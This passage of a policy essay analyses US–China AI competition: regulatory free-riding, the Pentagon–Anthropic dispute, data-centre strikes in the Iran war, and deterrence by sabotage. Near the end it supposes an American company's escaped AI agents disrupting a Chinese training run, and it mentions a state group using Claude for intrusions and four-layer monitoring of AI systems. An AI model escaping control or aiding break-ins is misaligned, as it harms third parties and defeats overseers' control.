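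The proposed ban would have covered laws that hardly affect how fast anyone can train a frontier model, such as those on hiring software and faked images. A government worried only about China could have overridden just the few laws on frontier AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser and technology investor, gave a broader reason in 2026. CGTN quoted him as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and blaming state legislatures and "woke" politicians in Washington.

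The best evidence for state free-riding is the executive order on early access to new models. Trump was due to sign a version on 21 May 2026, with company executives invited, but cancelled the event. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the version he signed in June cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The signed order also ruled out interpreting the review as a licensing requirement, according to The Washington Times (2026).

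Here a president named a rival state as his reason and the safety measure then became weaker, as we would expect from free-riding. But industry pressure could have produced the same result. Semafor quoted Politico's description of the shorter period as the AI industry's "latest victory". The order still created a new review, so even if fear of losing the lead weakened that measure, it did not reduce the protection already in place.

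### The Paris declaration

More than 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's closing declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. American officials had objected to international oversight of AI in general. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

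Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain's next steps are harder to interpret. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which continued to test frontier models. Later that month the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed a promised AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If the report is right, Britain, which has no leading AI company of its own, put off safety rules partly to please an ally.

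The refusals did not relax any safety rules, because the declaration was non-binding and mostly about access to AI, trust and sustainability. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity, saying it paid too little attention to AI's dangers. Kratsios's statement is more revealing, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma should want an enforceable treaty. His blanket refusal suggests that the administration either thinks no treaty could be enforced or expects to do better without one.

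Trump and Xi have since made a little progress. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at their Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". The channel could help prevent either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not oblige them to test or delay a model.

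### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about limits on military use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and, after talks broke down in February 2026, designated the company a supply-chain risk. That designation can shut a supplier out of defence work, and the laws behind it are mainly meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.

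The courts have split over the designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood as of mid-November.

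Fear of China is a poor explanation for the designation, because a government desperate to keep its lead would be reluctant to give up one of the best American models. The government might still free-ride by refusing limits that a foreign army would not observe. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth came close to stating that trade-off openly in a January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, which said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". He may have meant the alignment of AI models, or just agreement among military offices. But Pentagon officials also said they had no plans for the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude. They objected to a supplier deciding such things, and they could have objected even without a foreign rival.

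Whatever the government's motive, the designation gave other companies a reason to ask for fewer restrictions, because a company that insists on them may now lose the government's business to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

### Where rules have become stricter

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California acted in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek's R1. New York's governor signed its law in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. These laws suggest that a narrowing US lead does not automatically loosen rules, although state politicians have less reason to worry about the balance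 of power because national defence is not their job.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable models, and regulators have been able to fine developers since August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months, partly to help European businesses compete. The proposal left frontier developers' duties in place. Europe has few frontier companies, so it has less to lose from regulating them strictly than the United States does.

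China regulates public chatbots more tightly than the US government does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register many of their models before offering them to the public. Officials mainly check for illegal or politically unwelcome content, and those checks do little to show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published a second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which discusses loss of human control, but following it is voluntary.

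Some evidence suggests that China has loosened its rules too. The first draft of the 2023 chatbot rules would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version asked them to take effective measures to improve it and exempted systems that the public could not use. The State Council also listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. China was trying to catch up throughout this period, so both changes fit free-riding, but a simple desire for economic growth would explain them just as well.

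US federal policy changed after the summer's incidents. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies for four layers of control: monitoring by the company, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

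The administration then put more pressure on the companies. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They added that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, the government's practice is already stricter than the June order, which ruled out licensing.

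Congress has been slower. By mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As of early December it had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would check the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
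- **MONITOR Act.** Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. This is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

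None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of consumer and AI-safety groups had urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

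Washington moved towards more oversight in 2026 even though the gap with China was at a record low, which is some evidence against the idea that states free-ride. Accidents at home and worried voters seem to have influenced Washington more than China's progress did. But most of the new federal oversight is either voluntary or still only a bill, and the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take 18 months to start.

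### How fear of a rival state protects hasty companies

A government can end a prisoner's dilemma between its own companies by punishing those that rush. In the two-company game, a fine of more than 8 does this and raises the companies' combined payoff from −8 to 100. A government would need a strong reason to give up that gain, and fear of a foreign rival can be one.

If mutual care slowed both companies and raised the foreign rival's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the government should refuse to impose the fine only if it thinks a foreign victory would mean a loss of more than 540, since 20 percent of 540 is 108. That loss is more than five times the prize for winning. If care raised the rival's chance by 60 points, the threshold would fall to 180. These figures leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to the public, and including it would strengthen the case for the fine.

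The two explanations can therefore work together. The companies hurry because each gains from speed, and the government lets them because it fears what the rival state would do with a lead. This can happen even if every official cares about safety. A company that dislikes a rule can also appeal to the government's fear. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration for relief from state AI laws and cited China's progress, including DeepSeek's, as a reason.

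Sacks rejected the idea that AI companies are trapped in a race. When their leaders called for regulation in September 2026, he replied that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, Superville and Tang reported. He was right that the companies decide how fast they develop AI. But a company that stops alone may be overtaken by another, and competition law makes an agreement to stop risky. When the companies call for shared limits, they are partly asking the government to solve that problem.

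How much a safety rule helps China depends on whether it slows development or only delays release. A review before release delays sales, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the June order therefore saved American companies up to two months in bringing a product to market, and probably much less in developing better AI. A cap on the growth of capabilities, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, would slow development. The objection that China might catch up is therefore much stronger against a cap, unless China accepts a similar one.

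## Has any state attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it?

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to destroy it instead of speeding up its own AI development. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state has done so. States have bombed data centres, spies have stolen AI secrets and hackers have disrupted AI services, but no attacker is known to have announced that it aimed to halt a rival's progress in AI, and no credible reporting has established that aim. The closest candidate is an air strike on a computing centre at a university in Tehran.

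### Data centres in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the drone attack the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

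On 11 March another strike hit a Tehran data centre that held salary data for Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards, CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reported. The same day, a news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to attack. By early August Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

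Iran gave two reasons for attacking Amazon's data centres in Bahrain. Both could be true, and neither has anything to do with slowing American AI. Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) quoted the Iranian news agency Fars as saying that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. CNN reported that, after hitting Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July, Iran said the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) that the Revolutionary Guards also called that attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant.

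Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argued that the Gulf's data centres became targets because Washington had made them useful to its military. American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war. But nobody has shown publicly that the centres Iran hit were doing such work, and RUSI thought it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were. RUSI suggested that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and scare investors away from the Gulf.

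Iran's aim of scaring investors away comes closest to prevention, because it could slow the growth of American computing power. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that in April the Revolutionary Guards threatened the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners are building there. But Iran said it would strike only if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure. A state that wanted to stop American AI would have no reason to offer to spare the largest American AI data centre abroad.

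### The strike on Sharif University

On 6 April 2026 an air strike hit Sharif University of Technology, Iran's top engineering school. *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026) reported damage to the buildings of an AI centre whose staff had spent two years training Persian-language models. A student who worked there said the strike had destroyed most of the equipment and that the centre had no military connection. He thought the goal was to set Iran back scientifically. The university's data centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

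Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) went further, saying that AI systems linked to defence research may have been the intended target, but it cited only unnamed "reports". In an open letter to other universities, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the target was the campus's information and communication technology centre and did not mention AI. Associated Press' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) quoted an economics professor who said the attack had brought down all the university's web services, as one would expect from a hit on an ordinary university computer centre.

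The other targets make an anti-AI motive less likely. Iran's science ministry said that at least 30 universities had been attacked, and Hearst described damage to vaccine laboratories and a plasma and laser laboratory. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside universities. It accused one university of advanced weapons research, according to Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026), and another of developing parts for nuclear weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF says it hit Tehran university site* (2026). The European Union sanctioned Sharif in 2012 for allegedly helping Iran's military programmes.

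The United States and Israel had little reason to fear that Iran would overtake them in AI, since sanctions had cut Iranian researchers off from most foreign help. The war did have a preventive purpose, but the attackers said they feared a future Iranian nuclear bomb. Sharif's AI centre was probably hit as part of the effort to prevent one, or of a wider effort against Iranian military research.

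### Sabotage, theft and hacking

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's AI model training runs, and later sued him for 8 million yuan. He was not accused of working for a state, but the case shows that one person with the right access can disrupt training without a physical attack, and that a company may at first keep the sabotage quiet.

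The nearest thing to a cyberattack on a national AI champion came in January 2025, when DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" as its R1 model was becoming famous. A Chinese security company traced much of the traffic to American IP addresses. That is weak evidence of who was responsible, because attackers can use hijacked computers anywhere. The attack also disrupted DeepSeek's public service, which would be a strange target for a government trying to stop it from training better models.

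Theft is much better documented than attacks. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal discussions about its technology in 2023, though the company believed he had no ties to a foreign government.

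A state that steals a rival's AI secrets wants the rival to keep developing AI, because there will be more to steal later. Theft also helps the weaker side catch up, which makes a preventive attack less urgent. But the access needed to copy a model is often enough to damage it, so a government that has broken into a rival's AI company for information could later use the same access for sabotage.

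AI has also become a tool for ordinary hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and steal information. The group was using an American model, so it had good reason to want the model to keep running.

### How much do three quiet years prove?

We can learn very little from three years without an attack on a rival's AI programme, unless the danger was large to begin with. Suppose the chance of an attack is the same every year, and that everyone would hear about it. If that chance is 5%, three years without an attack are 86% likely (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

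| Yearly chance of an attack | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of at least one attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 40% |
| 20% | 51% | 89% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 99.9% |

The quiet since the end of 2023 is therefore good evidence against a yearly chance of 50%. Someone who initially thought 5% and 50% equally likely should now be 87% confident in the lower figure. If the choice were between 5% and 20%, that confidence should be only 63%. It would take 22 quiet years to favour no chance over a 5% chance by three to one, and a 5% yearly chance of war between nuclear powers is alarming.

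Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If outsiders would learn of only half of all attacks, then even with a 50% chance of an attack each year, there would be a 42% chance of three years passing with no known attack. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and did not officially admit it until 2018, although satellites could photograph the ruins. Corrupting a training run would leave no ruins to photograph, and engineers may mistake the sabotage for a software fault.

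The chance of an attack also probably changes from year to year. A state acting preventively has the most reason to attack shortly before its rival gains a permanent lead, so earlier years without an attack are weak evidence about what will happen then.

### Why a state might hold back

Burdette and Demelash considered three ways that pressure to prevent a rival's rise might lead to war over AGI. They judged such a war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

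There are good reasons to expect that difference. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do and may be able to use it to make an attack easier. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent to stop a technology whose value nobody has yet seen. If this is right, the leader, currently the United States, is the more likely attacker, and the danger will be greatest after one country has AGI and another is about to get it. No country has yet had a monopoly on AGI, and the gap between American and Chinese models is a few months.

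The only monopoly on a comparable technology ended without an attack. The United States was the sole nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people urged it to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. But it had few bombs at first, expected its monopoly to last longer than it did, and would have faced a huge war in Europe. A single case cannot show that monopolists usually hold back, but it shows that a state can have both the motive and the weapon and still not attack.

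Nuclear retaliation is the most obvious reason for restraint today. In the two-stage example of a declining state, an attack was worthwhile if the attacker's expected losses were below 5.6. Suppose the attacker would lose 1 from the attack itself and a further 100 if it started a nuclear war. A 4.6% chance of nuclear war is then enough to cancel the gain. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons that could survive an attack on data centres, so to attack, a leader would have to be very confident that the other side would not use them.

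An attack might also fail to do lasting damage. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Cloud to ground* observed that the big cloud companies' spare capacity around the world makes their networks behave like a military system built to survive attack. When Iran hit Amazon, the company told customers to move their work to other regions. An AI company can also keep copies of a model in several countries, and bombing one of its buildings does not destroy what its researchers know.

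Training the largest models is harder to move, because it needs many thousands of chips working closely together. UNIDIR noted that data centres can be as big as small cities, which makes them difficult to hide and very expensive to defend. Even so, an attacker may gain little time. If a rival's computing power doubles every year, destroying 30% of it sets the rival back by about six months, and destroying half sets it back by a year. The attacker would then have to strike again, and by then the rival would have fewer doubts about the attacker's intentions and would probably have started building underground.

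AI's military value is also uncertain, and a leader who isn't sure that a rival's AI will change the balance of power has a weak case for starting a war over it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military advantage of reaching AGI first is easy to overstate, because armed forces adapt to their opponents, which limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve. Experts also disagree about AGI's effect on nuclear weapons. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discuss whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

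The newsletter Import AI drew on Burdette and Demelash's work to describe a dilemma for people who warn governments about powerful AI. Officials cannot prepare for AI unless they understand how much it might change the world, but understanding this may make them more tempted to attack.

### What happened to nuclear programmes

Governments have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes several times, which makes these the best historical comparison.

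| Programme | What its opponents did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered a strike and decided against it | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq started a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran, around 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium |
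| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | They attacked again eight months later |

Only the Syrian strike seems to have ended the nuclear programme it targeted, and Syria fell into civil war four years later. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Israel's attack on Iraq made the problem worse in the long run, because it turned a hesitant nuclear weapons effort into a determined one that Iraq hid from inspectors. The 2025 bombing of Iran did not remove the problem either. Three weeks into the 2026 war, The Times of Israel still described securing Iran's highly enriched uranium as a possible objective that would require a complex and dangerous operation.

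In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so if the two countries had fought before, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. All three apply to the United States and China to some degree, though their armies last fought each other in Korea in the 1950s. But the study covered targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both have them, and that difference probably matters more than the similarities.

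The closest parallel is American officials' decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear programme, which William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed from declassified papers in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in 1963 his envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about working together to stop it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, that a strike would only delay the programme, and that American intelligence might not know about every site. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone.

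Much the same arguments apply to Chinese AI today. The outcome also supports the view that governments don't attack large countries just because they expect them to grow stronger. The countries they did bomb were much weaker than the attackers and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. This suggests that data centres in smaller countries are in more danger than those in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The strikes in the Gulf fit that pattern, although Iran had other motives.

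### When a rival's progress is hard to see

In Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides can see the power shift coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro asked what happens if they can't. They pointed out that most large and rapid power shifts come from a decision to build something, such as a nuclear weapon, rather than from ordinary economic growth. If everyone could see that decision, a state that expected to be attacked for it would not make it, so the threat alone would keep the peace.

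A state that can build a weapon in secret may hope to finish it before its rival can stop it, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without proof. Suppose the rival would lose 1 unit by attacking and 5 units if the weapon were finished. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the weapon is being built is above 20%. Suppose the rival initially puts that chance at 50% and sends inspectors who would find a real programme 60% of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate drops to 29%, which is still high enough to make attacking worthwhile.

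Debs and Monteiro used this argument to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Inspectors had found no active nuclear programme, and Iraq had none. War may still have seemed worthwhile to leaders who expected few losses and little expense, and who feared being wrong about the programme. Underestimating the losses and expense was a worse mistake than suspecting a programme that didn't exist.

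A government can also cause trouble by pretending to be stronger than it is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of the Soviet Union, which is said to have flown the same fighter planes past a military parade more than once to make its air force look bigger. AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate too, since bold claims about the next model attract investors. A foreign intelligence service that took every such claim literally would be constantly alarmed.

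Satellites can photograph an AI programme's data centres and their power supplies, but better training methods, which have helped Chinese companies keep up, are much harder to spot. AI also differs from a bomb in that companies build it mainly to sell. Threats can persuade a government to give up a weapon it has little other use for, but are much less likely to make it give up its most valuable industry.

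### Does the threat of sabotage already keep the peace?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) claims that rivals already deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, and calls this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

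Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that if one state is about to build a superintelligence, its rivals face disaster whether it succeeds or fails, since it will either control the AI and dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. On this argument, AI projects are easy to sabotage, so every state can expect to be attacked and has little to gain by trying to build a superintelligence. The attacks could start with spying and hidden damage to training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and end with missiles. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make these steps explicit, build data centres away from cities, and let each other inspect them.

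Critics doubt that a state would notice a rival's bid for dominance in time. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real bid each year, and spies would detect 80% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About 70% of alarms would then be false, and a state with the costs in the Iraq example would still attack in response to one.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). On the problem of detection, they argue that a project of this size involves thousands of people and enormous data centres, which gives spies many ways in. They also argue that deterrence has never required certainty, since a state that might be caught still has reason to hesitate. This is true of a state tempted to build, but it doesn't help one that is attacked by mistake when it was building nothing unusual.

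It is also unclear how far a rival's AI would have to advance to prompt an attack. AI improves a little with every model, so no single event marks the point as a nuclear test would. Hendrycks and Khoja suggested watching for AI that can do AI research by itself, so that each generation builds the next with little human help. This is a sensible line, but companies may cross it gradually. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and nobody is known to have sabotaged the company in response.

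That is some evidence against the claim that the threat of sabotage already works. If the threat were in place and China's government regarded accelerating AI research as an American bid for dominance, either Anthropic should have stopped or China should have acted. China may not think the line has been crossed, may have acted in secret, or may expect to catch up anyway. But the threat is unlikely to influence a company's training schedule when neither side has made it publicly or defined what would trigger it.

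Escalation is the most serious worry. CSIS recommended that the United States treat an attack on its critical technology companies as an attack on the country itself, and respond to the first one with "decisive force". If Washington adopted that policy, a Chinese cyberattack meant only to spoil a training run could start a war. American officials might also mistake such a cyberattack for the start of an attack on American forces, because the military uses the same cloud companies as everyone else.

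Supporters can answer that a state would begin with the mildest sabotage. Stuxnet damaged Iran's programme without starting a war, and Iran took a long time to work out why its centrifuges were failing. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and mild sabotage did not end its programme. If spoiling a few training runs also fails to stop a superpower, its rival has to choose between accepting defeat and escalating to missile strikes.

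MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, on which it is based, because it requires a state to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, so both sides are safe as long as neither attacks first. Some American analysts have proposed that Washington consider bombing Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first, though no government is known to have adopted this as policy.

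### Restraint, resilience and talks

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to great powers threatening each other's AI programmes. Restraint could mean a leading state declaring that it will not use AI to disarm its rivals' nuclear forces, and assurance could mean letting the rivals verify this. The declaration alone faces the commitment problem, because a state with superintelligence could break it. It would be more credible if the state also did something hard to reverse, such as leaving its rivals' nuclear submarines untracked or building its data centres so that outsiders can monitor how they are used.

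A country can become more resilient without relying on anyone's promises. RAND has proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout, modelled on the developments that made the Cold War's nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and prepare to counter any new military abilities that AI might give a rival. Missiles hidden in submarines had a similar effect in the Cold War, because an enemy that could not destroy them had less to gain by striking first. A country confident that its forces would survive even against a rival with AGI would fear a smaller shift in power and have less reason to attack.

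A government can't pursue both resilience and MAIM for the same data centres, though. MAIM works only if AI projects remain easy to sabotage, while RAND wants to make American ones harder to sabotage. Resilience looks like the better choice for two nuclear powers, because it still works if one of them misreads the other, which is when a threat of sabotage is most dangerous. But resilience does nothing to stop either side from building an AI it can't control, which was half of what Hendrycks and his co-authors were worried about.

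American and Chinese officials have talked about AI but agreed on very little. They held their first formal talks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest example of declared restraint so far. Both sides gave up almost nothing, since neither wanted to hand over that decision, but the affirmation addresses one way AI might frighten a nuclear power into acting early.

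The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 could be more useful in a crisis, for instance if an American company's escaped AI agents caused a training run in Shanghai to fail. After the summer's break-ins, that is no longer far-fetched. But the channel will help only if each side believes what the other says through it.

In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered, including in years when they were close to war. No such agreement protects AI data centres. The largest would be easy to list, since they are already visible in satellite images, but the United States and China would have to decide whether to include data centres that also serve the military. After the war in the Gulf, both governments know that an enemy may well say such data centres should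 not be on the list.
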